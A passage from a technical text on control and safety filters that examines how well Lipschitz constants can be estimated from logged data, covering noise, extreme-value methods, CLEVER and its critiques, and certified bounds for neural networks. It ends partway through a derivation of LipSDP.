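The system x⁺ = 1.2x + u from the previous section, with the policy u = −0.7x, shows how logged data can give too low an estimate. With x and u together as the input, the system's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is √(1.2² + 1²), or about 1.56. But every logged step satisfies both u = −0.7x and x⁺ = 0.5x, so each quotient is 0.5/√(1 + 0.7²), or about 0.41, however long the system runs. The estimate is low because the logged data lie on one line in a two-dimensional space, even though the function has no bump and the data have no noise.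 A safety filter overrides the controller, so it needs a bound that also holds off that line. To collect data there, the engineer can add random variations to the inputs while logging, provided that the variations are safe.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) calls the estimated Lipschitz constant "critical prior knowledge" for its method and proposes to compute it from the largest slopes in an offline dataset, with a statistical correction. The correction cannot account for how the dynamics change in directions that the dataset does not cover.

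### How many samples are enough

A function can have a steep bump narrow enough to fit between the samples, so no fixed number of samples gives an accurate estimate for every Lipschitz function. A finite number is enough only if there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) works out how many samples are needed under such a limit, and Huang's thesis gives the results in detail.

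The theorem concerns functions with a single output on a d-dimensional cube with side M. It assumes that no second partial derivative exceeds K in absolute value. Suppose an estimation method guarantees an error below ε for every such function, where ε is less than M · K. Then, even without noise, it needs at least

n ≥ (C · M · K / ε)^d

samples, with C = 1/20 for the Euclidean norm. The method may choose its own sample points. The true Lipschitz constant does not appear in the formula, so a gentle function is no easier than a steep one.

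The exponent comes from a packing argument. If the slope changes at a rate of at most K, raising it by ε takes a distance of about ε/K. A bump that adds ε to the Lipschitz constant therefore fits into a cell whose width is a small multiple of ε/K, and the cube has room for roughly (M · K/ε)^d such cells. With fewer samples than cells, at least one cell contains no sample. The function with a bump in that cell and the function without it agree on all the data but have different Lipschitz constants.

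For a cube of side 1 with K = 10 and a desired error of 0.01, M · K/ε = 1000 and the minimum is 50^d samples. In two dimensions this is 2,500, which is easy to collect. In six dimensions it is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, which would take a robot logging ten steps per second about 50 years. For the 12 dimensions of Knuth and colleagues' quadrotor, it is about 2.4 × 10²⁰.

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves an error below ε with a number of samples proportional to (M · K/ε)^d for any fixed d. No method can improve on this rate of growth, but the upper and lower bounds on the number of samples are still far apart. In the two-dimensional example, at least 2,500 samples are necessary, while the algorithm's guarantee requires more than six billion with the constants in the thesis. Huang did not try to optimise these constants, so the number actually needed probably lies well inside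 that range.

The theorem also shows that the engineer in the bump example was missing a value for K, which has to come from a source other than the log. No finite K fits the triangular bump, because it has corners. A smooth bump of the same width and steepness requires a K of at least 2,000, because its slope has to rise from 0 to 5 and return to 0 within a distance of 0.005. If the engineer considers such a bump possible and wants an error below 0.5, the theorem requires at least 200 samples, more than the 51 on the grid. If physics limits K to 10, no such bump can exist, and the engineer can even use that limit to turn the estimate into an upper bound.

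### What noise does to the quotients

Measurement noise pushes the estimate up. If each measured output is within ē of the true one, two measurements can differ by up to 2ē more than the true outputs do. This adds up to 2ē divided by the distance between the inputs to the slope between them. With ē = 0.001, the added slope is at most 0.1 for inputs 0.02 apart, but can be 20 for inputs 0.0001 apart. As more data is collected, it contains closer pairs of inputs, and the estimate tends to grow without limit.

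This does not reliably cancel the downward bias. On the grid that misses the bump, noise of this size can raise the estimate from 0.1 to at most 0.2, still far below 5.1. With much denser data, the same noise can produce estimates in the hundreds even if there is no bump. Whether the estimate is above or below the true constant depends largely on the sample spacing.

One remedy is to ignore close pairs. *A Gradient Sampling Algorithm for Noisy Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) suggests this for a rough estimate from an optimiser's successive points, because a quotient is reasonable only when the distance between the points is large relative to the error in the function values. But only close pairs can reveal a narrow feature. If the engineer discards all pairs less than 0.02 apart, the bump cannot produce a quotient above 1.35, no matter how many samples land on it.

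Calliess (2018), in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, keeps the close pairs and subtracts an allowance λ for noise. The estimator, which belongs to a prediction method called LACKI, is

L̂ = max (‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ − λ) / ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖  over all pairs i ≠ j,

or a known lower bound on L if that is larger. When λ is at least 2ē, the subtraction removes everything that noise can have added to the numerator. The estimate then stays bounded, and it is again at most L.

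Calliess demonstrates the effect on the function |cos(2πx)| + x with random noise of up to 0.5 in either direction. The example estimates the Hölder constant with exponent 0.5, a variant of the Lipschitz constant that uses the square root of the distance instead of the distance. The estimate is 128 with λ = 0 and 2.4 with the correct λ = 1. The true value on the interval from 0 to 1 is about 2.57, so the corrected estimate is slightly too small, as expected.

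This works only if the engineer knows the noise level quite accurately. According to Huang, the estimate still diverges as data accumulate if the assumed noise bound is too small, and it settles permanently below L if the bound is too large. In Huang's experiments, a bound 20 per cent too large prevented any visible convergence.

A generous noise bound lowers the estimated Lipschitz constant, although engineers normally treat such a bound as cautious. Suppose the noise in the bump example is at most 0.005 and the engineer enters 0.02. Then λ is 0.04, which is 0.03 more than noise can produce. The model error rises by only 0.0255 on the steep side of the bump, so the subtraction removes the whole rise. However dense the data, the estimate never exceeds about 0.09, which is less than even the background slope.

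Calliess calls the estimator "lazy" because it picks the smallest constant consistent with the data and the assumed noise. This is sensible for prediction, where one prefers the simplest function that fits. A worst-case proof needs an upper bound on the true constant, which the data alone cannot provide.

LACKI has a convergence theorem. At a distance ρ from the nearest sample, its prediction error is at most (L̂ + L) · ρ + λ/2 + ē, where L is the true Lipschitz constant. The part that depends on distance therefore vanishes as the samples fill the domain. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) extends the convergence result to random bounded noise. The theorem justifies using LACKI to learn the dynamics, but an engineer with a finite log cannot calculate the error bound without L, which the theorem doesn't provide.

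Keslin handles noise by averaging repeated measurements, assuming that a simulation can be run several times with the same input. For each candidate constant, the method finds the function with that constant that best fits the averages, relative to the estimated noise. The estimate is the smallest candidate whose best fit is within a set threshold. Keslin chooses the threshold so that the true function fails this test with probability α. The estimate therefore exceeds the true constant with probability at most α.

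Keslin proves that this lower bound converges to the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows. The paper also suggests choosing a large α, which makes an overestimate more likely and so "in some sense" gives an upper bound. But raising α only makes the function follow the measured averages more closely, so if the noise is small and no sample lies in the bump, the estimate stays near 0.1 for any reasonable α.

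### Fitting a plane in each cell

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, LCLS (Lipschitz constant estimation by least squares regression), reduces noise by averaging. It divides the domain into small cells, fits a plane to the samples in each cell by least squares, and takes the slope of the steepest plane as the estimate. It needs no bound on the noise. For the estimate to converge to the true constant, the noise must have zero mean and finite variance and be uncorrelated between samples, and the cells must shrink while the number of samples in each one grows fast enough.

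LCLS is also faster, because its computing time grows linearly with the number of samples, while the time needed to compare all pairs grows quadratically. On a test function with three inputs and bounded noise, LCLS reached an error below 0.5 in 8.5 seconds, whereas the pairwise estimator took about 4,000 seconds even with the correct noise bound. However, the pairwise estimator needed fewer samples, which matters more than computing time if collecting each sample requires running a machine.

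Averaging can also hide steep features. If the engineer divides the interval in the bump example into cells of width 0.02, starting at 0, the bump sits in the middle of the cell from 0.50 to 0.52, and its rising and falling sides cancel. The fitted slope there is 0.1, even with a million evenly spread samples. Cells of width 0.01 give about 2.6, and only cells of width 0.005 give 5.1. The engineer needs K to choose the width in advance. LCLS runs without K, but its finite-sample guarantee requires the number of cells along each side to be at least a multiple of M · K/ε.

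The cell width also determines how much noise costs. Cells of width ε/K make (M · K/ε)^d cells in total. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a cell contains m samples, the error in the fitted slope is roughly σ/√m divided by the cell width. To bring this down to ε, m has to be about σ²K²/ε⁴. With K = 10, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.001, this is already around 10,000 samples per cell. Multiplying by the number of cells gives the total:

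σ² · M^d · K^(d+2) / ε^(d+4)

The rate that Huang and colleagues prove has an additional factor of log(M · K/ε). It arises because the estimate is a maximum, so a single cell with a large error can spoil it. For Gaussian noise and uniformly random samples, they show that no method can beat this rate as ε goes to zero, and that LCLS achieves it. (Strictly, the result is about finding a point where the function is nearly as steep as anywhere, which is how most estimators work anyway.)

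In two dimensions, halving the error ε takes 4 times as many samples without noise and at least 64 times as many with noise. Huang points out that the rate with noise is also the optimal rate for estimating all the partial derivatives over the entire domain. Estimating only the largest slope therefore doesn't reduce the number of samples needed asymptotically.

### The slope at the current state

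Some filters measure the slope only at the system's current state instead of searching the whole domain. The aircraft-wing filter in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* does this at every control step, using the tiny perturbations described in the previous section. It uses the slope to calculate a limit on the distance between the next state and the safe outcome of each selected stored neighbour. If the limit is within the safety margin for every selected neighbour, the paper treats the input as guaranteed safe.

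The slope at one point does not bound how fast the function changes nearby. In the bump example, the slope at 0.50 is 0.1. If the nearest stored point is at 0.51, the filter allows for a change of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but the actual change is 0.026. The same happens with ordinary smooth functions. The slope of x² at zero is zero, so a filter that measures it there would allow for no change at a distance of 0.5, where the function has risen by 0.25. On any region that contains the current state, the slope at that state is at most the Lipschitz constant, so this step also errs on the unsafe side, although the paper remarks that estimating the constants locally "introduces conservatism".

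The component-wise check also has a gap, because its limit on component i depends on the difference between the two states in that component and the difference between the inputs, but not on the differences in the other components. For example, two states of the corridor robot may have the same distance to the wall, the same input, and speeds that differ by 0.5 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the distances differ by about 5 centimetres, but the check on distance allows no difference. The check on speed may not catch the problem, because it compares the difference in speed only with the limits on speed.

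Tiny perturbations also require a model, because nobody can move a real wing by a millionth of a degree, hold everything else fixed and repeat the same time step, and real sensor noise would hide the result. The filter therefore measures its model's slope. An engineer can improve the estimate by evaluating that slope at many states in the region and taking the largest value, but like Strongin's estimator, this is a maximum over samples and is biased downward.

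## Correcting the estimate statistically

Multiplying the largest difference quotient in a log by a fixed safety factor, however large, does not guarantee a value at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. *On Using Estimates of Lipschitz Constants in Global Optimization* (1990) describes a class of functions for which an optimiser that relies on such a factor misses the optimum, whatever factor it uses. Statistical methods instead try to estimate from the quotients how far the largest one falls below the true constant.

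If the quotients were spread evenly between 0 and L, the largest of nine independent quotients would be 0.9L on average, and multiplying it by 10/9 would remove the bias. In practice the distribution is unknown, but the largest quotients give some idea of how quickly they thin out towards the top, and a statistician can use this to extrapolate to their upper limit. Adding a margin for the uncertainty of the extrapolation should then give a value that exceeds L with a chosen probability.

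### The extreme-value procedure

Wood and Zhang proposed such an extrapolation in 1996 for functions of one variable. Knuth and colleagues apply it to the model error f − g in five steps:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of points from the domain, compute the quotient of each pair and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for many batches to get a list of batch maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed maxima most probable.
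4. Compare the fitted distribution with the observed one in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between the two. If the test rejects the fit at the 5 per cent level, report failure.
5. Otherwise, take the upper endpoint of the fitted distribution and add a margin.

The choice of distribution comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. As the batches grow, the distribution of the rescaled maximum can approach only three families, if it settles down at all. Two of them, the Gumbel and Fréchet distributions, have no upper limit. The reverse Weibull distribution has one. Under it, the probability that a batch maximum is at most w is

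exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β)  for w < γ, and 1 for w ≥ γ.

Here α sets the scale, β the shape, and γ is the endpoint. If the maxima follow this distribution, γ equals the Lipschitz constant. The final estimate is

L̂ = γ̂ + Φ⁻¹(ρ) · ξ,

where γ̂ is the fitted endpoint, ξ is its standard error, and Φ⁻¹(ρ) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability ρ. For ρ = 0.975 it is 1.96.

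### Tests on simulated robots

Knuth and colleagues tested the procedure in 2020 with ρ = 0.975. Their planner needs the constants of f − g and of the two parts of the model, g₀ and g₁, so they put the probability that all three estimates are valid at ρ³, or about 0.93. The estimates in this table are for f − g:

| | 2D system | 6D quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Training points | 9,000 | 9 million |
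| Extra points for estimating L | 1,000 | 1 million |
| p-value of the fit (rejected below 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Fitted endpoint γ̂ | 0.117 | 0.205 |
| Margin | 0.0007 | 0.011 |
| Error bound ε | 0.215 | 0.134 |
| Worst tracking error | 0.199 | about 0.01 |
| Worst tracking error of the baseline | 15.2 | 153 |

The baseline planned with a learned model but ignored the error bound and the trusted domain. To give it an advantage, Knuth and colleagues also ran it with a model trained on all the data and counted the smaller error. Its plans still led the system into regions where the model was badly wrong. In an obstacle course, the quadrotor never collided over 500 random seeds when following plans made with the error bound, while a baseline plan ended in a collision. On a simulated robot arm with seven joints, the worst tracking error was 0.038, compared with 1.265 for the baseline.

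These results are good evidence for planning close to the training data, but weaker evidence that the estimates of L were large enough, because a plan can succeed even when its constant is too small. On the quadrotor, the worst error was less than a tenth of ε, so an underestimate would probably have gone unnoticed. The 2D system comes closer to testing the estimate, since its worst error reached 93 per cent of the bound.

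### What "valid with probability ρ" means

The probability ρ refers to the random choice of sample points. If the engineer repeated the procedure many times on the same robot, with new samples each time, about 97.5 per cent of the estimates should exceed the true constant. Any single estimate is either valid for every run of the robot or invalid for every run. Knuth and colleagues see this as a strength, because the chance of failure does not grow with the number of runs. But if a manufacturer ships a thousand identical robots with the same estimate, it will be valid for all of them or for none, rather than for about 975.

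Knuth and colleagues obtain ρ³ by assuming independent samples for the three estimates. This assumption matters little, because even if the failures are related, the chance of at least one is at most 3 × 0.025. All three estimates therefore hold with probability at least 0.925, compared with 0.927 under independence. For the quadrotor, g₀(x) = x has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so only two constants were unknown.

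The search for the trusted domain is a bigger problem. It re-estimates L until ε is smaller than the radius of the balls. An estimate that is too low makes the search more likely to stop, so the result is biased towards underestimates. The probability ρ applies to a single estimate on a fixed domain, not to one selected in this way.

The margin also grows suspiciously little as ρ rises. On the quadrotor, the standard error is about 0.0056, so raising ρ from 0.975 to 0.999999 would raise the estimate only from 0.216 to 0.232. The margin covers uncertainty about γ but not the possibility that the maxima don't follow the assumed reverse Weibull distribution.

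### Why the stated probability can be wrong

Knuth and colleagues point out that ρ is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches, because the theorem is about that limit. The batch size needed in practice depends on the unknown function. In their 2D test, the 1,000 extra points make only 500 disjoint pairs, which the procedure has to divide among its batches.

Suppose a model error on the 12-dimensional unit cube has a slope of at most 0.1 everywhere except in a single cone-shaped bump of radius 0.1 and height 0.5, where the slope is 5. An error of 0.5 could easily cause a collision. But the bump fills only about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² of the cube, so the chance that any of a million random points lands in it is about 1 in 750,000. If they all miss, the data are the same as they would be without the bump. The fit may then be excellent, and the procedure will return a value near 0.1 with a stated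 0.975 probability of being valid, although the actual probability for this function is around one in a million.

No method that uses only sampled values can guarantee an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant with a fixed probability for all Lipschitz functions, because a steep bump can be narrow enough to fall between the samples. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) likewise calls a guaranteed upper bound intractable without further regularity assumptions. The previous section's limit on how fast the slope can change is one such assumption.

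The maxima of sampled slopes do not always approach a reverse Weibull distribution, because the maxima of a bounded quantity can also approach a Gumbel distribution. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022), which uses the procedure to design controllers from data, incorrectly argues that the maxima must belong to the reverse Weibull family because the quotients of a Lipschitz function are bounded and only that family has an upper limit. Consider a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with slope 1 − 1/(1 − ln x). Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but a randomly sampled slope is within t of 1 with probability only e^(1 − 1/t), which is about 1 in 8,000 for t = 0.1 and 1 in 180 million for t = 0.05. Slopes near 1 are so rare that the maxima approach a Gumbel distribution, so the fitted endpoint has no theoretical justification.

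A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test cannot establish that the fitted distribution is correct. Passing means only that the data do not clearly contradict the fit, and with few maxima the test rejects hardly any fit. The standard p-value also assumes that the distribution was fixed before anyone looked at the data, but here the engineer fitted it to the same maxima, which makes the test easier to pass. The test is also most sensitive in the middle of the distribution, while L depends on the upper end.

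The margin assumes that the error in γ̂ is normally distributed. For a maximum-likelihood fit of this family, that is justified only if the shape parameter β is above 2, but β is 1 for a function of one variable whose slope has a smooth peak inside the domain.

The procedure also needs independent samples from the whole domain. Knuth and colleagues could draw them because their systems were simulated. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* instead proposes drawing the batches repeatedly from one offline dataset, and uses the fitted endpoint as the estimate without adding a margin. The batch maxima can never exceed the largest quotient in that dataset. As the batches grow, nearly all the maxima equal that quotient, which the engineer already had as a lower bound.

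Noise in the outputs can remove the endpoint, and Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may then be unbounded. With noise, the chance that a random pair has a quotient above q shrinks only like q^(−d) for large q, where d is the number of inputs. The maxima then approach a Fréchet distribution, which has no upper limit. With enough maxima, the goodness-of-fit test should detect this. But for large d, the Fréchet and reverse Weibull families both look much like a Gumbel distribution, so a short list of maxima may still pass the test.

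### CLEVER and the staircase

Machine-learning researchers have used the same statistics to measure how easily an attacker can fool an image classifier. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER. Let m be the network's output for the class it predicts minus its output for another class. If m is 3 at some image and has Lipschitz constant 2 around it, an attacker has to change the image by at least 1.5 to make the other class win. CLEVER estimates this distance as m/L̂, capped at the radius within which it samples. If L̂ is too small, the score overstates the network's robustness.

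A network's gradients are easy to compute, so CLEVER samples gradient norms instead of quotients. For each image, Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 points, fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima and used its endpoint as L̂, without a margin. Close to 100 per cent of the fits passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but L̂ was still sometimes too low. For the classifier Inception-v3, an attack that aimed for the least likely class succeeded on 25 per cent of the images with a smaller change than the score, so L̂ must have been below the true constant for those images. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small, and for two other large networks the share was only 4 per cent.

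Wood and Zhang's original method, which uses quotients between pairs of points, did much worse than CLEVER. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the attack needed an average change of 2.4. CLEVER gave an average score of 1.3, while the pairwise method gave 9.9.

The number of inputs, d, helps explain the difference. Suppose the slope has a single smooth peak inside the domain. A sampled gradient norm is within t of L only if the point lies near the peak, which has probability proportional to t^(d/2). For a quotient, both points have to lie near the peak and the line between them has to run close to the steepest direction, which has probability proportional to t^((3d − 1)/2). With 12 inputs, halving the gap between the largest sample and L takes 64 times as many gradients but about 185,000 times as many pairs, and an engineer who has only a log of the robot's motion has to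 use pairs.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a counterexample by taking an ordinary network that is easy to fool and rounding its input to a fixed set of levels, for instance 255 per unit. The network works as before with slightly less precision. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust, as if it were constant.

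CLEVER is meant only for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, which a staircase does not, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If the ramps take up a fraction p of each step, their slope is 1/p, and a random point lands on one with probability p. For a single input and p = 10⁻⁸, all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples miss the ramps with probability above 99 per cent. CLEVER then estimates the rounding function's constant as zero, when it is actually 100 million. The pairwise method also fails, because quotients between distant points would give about 1, the staircase's average slope.

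Goodfellow's more general objection is that CLEVER gives no warning of such failures. A user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed, and Goodfellow cautions that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Numerical rounding can flatten a function without anyone intending it, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates and the computer rounds its gradient to zero.

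The CLEVER team replied the same year. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued that the score is meant for designers who can see inside their network and can therefore compute gradients as if the rounding step were not there. They tested this on 100 images with a 121-layer network, using coarse rounding and JPEG compression as the flattening steps. With the second most likely class as the target, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither step made the network look more robust. They concluded that this approach remedies Goodfellow's concerns.

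It remedies the staircase if the designer knows about it. Goodfellow had already allowed for this case, and the reply offers no way to detect a flattening that nobody knows about. The reply helps even less with a physical system, because an engineer can remove a rounding step from a network's code but can't inspect the true dynamics for the equivalent, such as a narrow range of speeds in which the tyres begin to slip.

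### Estimating the whole distribution of slopes

In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) estimate the Lipschitz constant without choosing a family of distributions. They use archived data to compute a safe initial controller for a partly unknown system, which requires the Lipschitz constant of the unknown part. Their method uses all the quotients, not only the maxima. It places a small smooth hump, called a kernel, at each quotient and averages the humps to estimate the density. The estimate of L is the largest value at which this density is still above a small threshold.

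In tests of the method on five functions of one variable, with 100 runs for each setting, every estimate was above the true constant, even for a function designed to defeat Strongin's estimator. For |cos(πx)|, whose constant is about 3.14, the average estimate was 3.36 with 100 points and the larger of the two thresholds. These results are encouraging, but functions of one variable are the easiest case.

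The amount by which the estimate exceeds the largest quotient depends on the width of the humps and on the threshold, neither of which contains information about slopes that the data missed. On the 12-dimensional example with the hidden bump, the method would return a value slightly above the background slope. It can even return less than a quotient it has observed. With 500 points, there are 124,750 quotients. If the humps are Gaussian with width 0.05, a single steep pair adds at most 0.00006 to the density, so it would take about 160 similar quotients to reach a threshold of 0.01. An engineer can prevent this by never accepting an estimate below the largest quotient.

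Chakrabarty and colleagues also prove a sample bound, for twice continuously differentiable functions and n uniformly random points. With probability at least 1 − 3·exp(−nκδ^(2d − 1)), some pair has a quotient of at least

(1 − δ)L − C₀δ.

This shows how quickly the largest quotient approaches L from below, but not how likely the kernel estimate is to be above L. The constants κ and C₀ are unknown in practice. Halving δ at the same confidence takes 2^(2d − 1) times as many points, a factor of 2 for one input, 2,048 for six and more than eight million for twelve. The method also assumes that the function is as steep somewhere in the convex hull of the samples as it is anywhere, which may not be true for an archive of cautious driving.

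### Guarantees for most pairs

The *scenario approach* gives a probability that holds for finite samples, without assuming any family of distributions. It replaces a condition that should hold everywhere with the same condition at N independent random samples. It then bounds the share of unsampled cases that can violate the condition. If L̂ is the largest quotient among N independent pairs, the chance that more than a fraction v of all pairs have a larger quotient is at most

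(1 − v)^N.

About 6,900 sampled pairs are enough to be 99.9 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of all pairs have a slope above L̂. This confidence statement holds for any function, but a safety proof needs every pair's slope to be at most L̂. In the 12-dimensional example, only about 3 in a trillion pairs have a point in the bump, so the confidence statement is true even with L̂ near 0.1.

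Random pairs in 12 dimensions are also mostly far apart, whereas a safety filter compares the current state with its nearest logged neighbour. A small share of violations among distant pairs is therefore weak evidence that violations are rare among close ones.

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses similar reasoning. It corrects the quotients for bounded noise in both inputs and outputs, then concludes from a standard result in learning theory that with enough data the estimate is close to the true constant L with high probability. Results of this type limit how often a learned rule is wrong on new samples, but an estimate can satisfy the inequality for nearly all pairs and still be far below L.

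Going from most cases to all cases requires knowing how fast the function can change between samples. *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (2022) makes this step by assuming Lipschitz continuity, so using it to find a Lipschitz constant would require already having another one. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), the scenario approach gives only probabilistic guarantees, even for deterministic systems, and typically needs independent, identically distributed data, while methods based on Lipschitz continuity can give deterministic guarantees.

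Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks*, combine the two. They certify the stability of a network of 10,000 oscillators with unknown dynamics by checking conditions on sampled data and adding a Lipschitz margin for the gaps between samples. Their guarantee has confidence 1 only if the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is given. They estimate the constant from data using the extreme-value procedure with its goodness-of-fit test and margin, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

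### Lower bounds that are reported as such

Some recent work, such as Keslin's lower confidence bound described in the previous section, does not attempt an upper bound. If the measurement noise is normally distributed, the confidence level of Keslin's bound, unlike ρ, holds for a finite number of samples and does not depend on the shape of the function.

Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, try to make the lower bound as tight as possible for neural networks. Their algorithm divides the domain into regions and keeps sampling gradients in the region that looks most promising, either because its gradients are large or variable or because it has few samples. On small networks whose exact constant they could compute, the estimate from 50,000 samples came close to it. They state that the result is always a lower bound, so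 it is useful for checking how loose a certified upper bound is, but a safety proof can't use it as the constant.

*DiSKO* (November 2026), a control method, is less careful about the direction of the error. It needs a constant that is valid over an entire ball of states, but it computes an upper bound on the rate of change only at sampled points and takes the largest value, with no correction for the points in between. The paper correctly calls the result an approximation, but the theorem that uses it requires an upper bound. The designer chose the function in this case, so computing a proper bound is at least possible. For functions known only from data, *Smooth Sailing* (2025), a paper on statistical inference from spatial data, concludes that domain knowledge must ultimately guide the choice of the constant.

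## Computing a certified upper bound for a neural network

Unlike the machine it imitates, the learned model g has a known formula. Each layer of a feedforward network has its own weight matrix and bias vector. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix, adds the vector, and applies an activation function such as ReLU to every entry of the result. The last layer usually has no activation function. Because the weights and biases are known, the engineer can compute a *certified upper bound*, a value proved to be at least the Lipschitz constant of g, without sampling.

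### Multiplying the layers' norms

The simplest certified bound treats each layer separately. Let W be a layer's weight matrix. For two inputs x and y the biases cancel, so the results before the activation function differ by W(x − y). The *spectral norm* ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, so the length of this difference is at most ‖W‖ · ‖x − y‖. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, and applying it to each entry therefore cannot increase the distance. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖W‖, and feeding one layer into the next multiplies the constants. A network with weight matrices W₁ to W_{ℓ+1} therefore satisfies

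L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_{ℓ+1}‖.

Some activation functions are steeper than ReLU, so the bound must also include their Lipschitz constants. Luo and colleagues list constants of 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid, about 1.1 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU. For a network with ten GELU layers, multiplying only the spectral norms omits a factor of about 3.4, and the result may be below the network's true Lipschitz constant.

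If a model predicts the change in the state and adds it to the current state, the current state contributes 1 to the bound. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that a network with such shortcuts can be bounded by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding up the products. This works only if every component has a finite constant. Dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite global constant because its slope grows with the size of its input, so a model that uses it has only local constants.

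Training code usually rescales the data as well, for example by dividing each speed by the standard deviation of the speeds. If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres per second, the rescaling makes the model five times as sensitive to speed as one would calculate from its first weight matrix alone. The input and output rescalings are linear layers too, so the engineer has to include them in the product.

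### Exact computation is NP-hard

The product can overestimate the Lipschitz constant because there may be no input for which every layer stretches by its largest factor at once. The exact constant is hard to compute. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. The Jacobian is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the Jacobian over the on–off patterns that occur. With 100 hidden neurons, there are about 10³⁰ conceivable patterns.

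Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a network's Lipschitz constant is at most a given number. (They call it a two-layer network because it has two weight matrices.) Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), approximating the Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is also NP-hard once a network has two hidden layers. For the norms that take the sum or the maximum of the absolute entries, Jordan and Dimakis ruled out polynomial-time algorithms that get within a factor of d^(1−c), where d is the number of inputs and c is any positive number. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which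 holds that certain logic problems take exponential time.

These results describe the worst case, and a small model can be much easier to certify. One hidden layer of 100 ReLUs divides a three-dimensional input space into at most 166,751 regions on which the network is linear. The corridor robot's model has three inputs (distance, speed and braking command), so a computer could check every region. With 12 inputs, there can be about 10¹⁵ regions. Froese and colleagues show that, under the same hypothesis, this kind of enumeration is essentially the best possible method.

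Replacing an exact maximum with a search can also invalidate a certificate. Scaman and Virmaux proposed a tighter bound, SeqLip, which splits the network into pairs of neighbouring layers and maximises over the activation slopes between them. They tried all patterns for layers of up to about 20 neurons and used gradient ascent for larger ones. Gradient ascent may stop below the maximum, so the result may be below the Lipschitz constant. In tests where they could compute the exact maximum, gradient ascent had an error of at most 1 per cent, but a certificate needs a proof for the specific network.

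### Deriving LipSDP for one hidden layer

*LipSDP*, introduced by Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, gives a proven bound that is tighter than the product bound. It uses the fact that a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, which the product bound does not use. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, illustrate the benefit with the function σ(μx) − σ(λx), where μ > λ > 0. The best general bound is μ + λ if the slopes of σ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, but it drops to μ if they lie between 0 and 1.

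Take a network with one hidden layer,

g(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and two inputs x and y. Let δ = x − y be the change in the input and p = W₁δ the change in what the hidden neurons receive. Let q be the change in what they put out. The network's output then changes by W₂q. The aim is to find a number ρ such that

‖W₂q‖² ≤ ρ‖δ‖²  for all x and y,

because √ρ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

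Start with a single hidden neuron i. Its activation function has slopes between 0 and 1, so qᵢ = s · pᵢ for some s between 0 and 1. Therefore

qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) = s(1 − s)pᵢ² ≥ 0.

The value of s depends on x, y and the biases, but the inequality always holds. The rest of the derivation uses only this inequality, not the exact shape of the activation function.

Next, multiply each neuron's inequality by 2λᵢ, where the *multiplier* λᵢ is a non-negative number to be chosen later, and add them all up. If T is the diagonal matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal, the sum is

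2qᵀT(p − q) ≥ 0.

Now suppose that ρ and the multipliers satisfy

ρ‖δ‖² − ‖W₂q‖² ≥ 2qᵀT(W₁δ − q)

for all vectors δ and q, including combinations that the network never produces. When δ and q do come from the network, the right-hand side is at least zero. The left-hand side is then at least zero too, which is the inequality we wanted.

Collecting all the terms on one side gives

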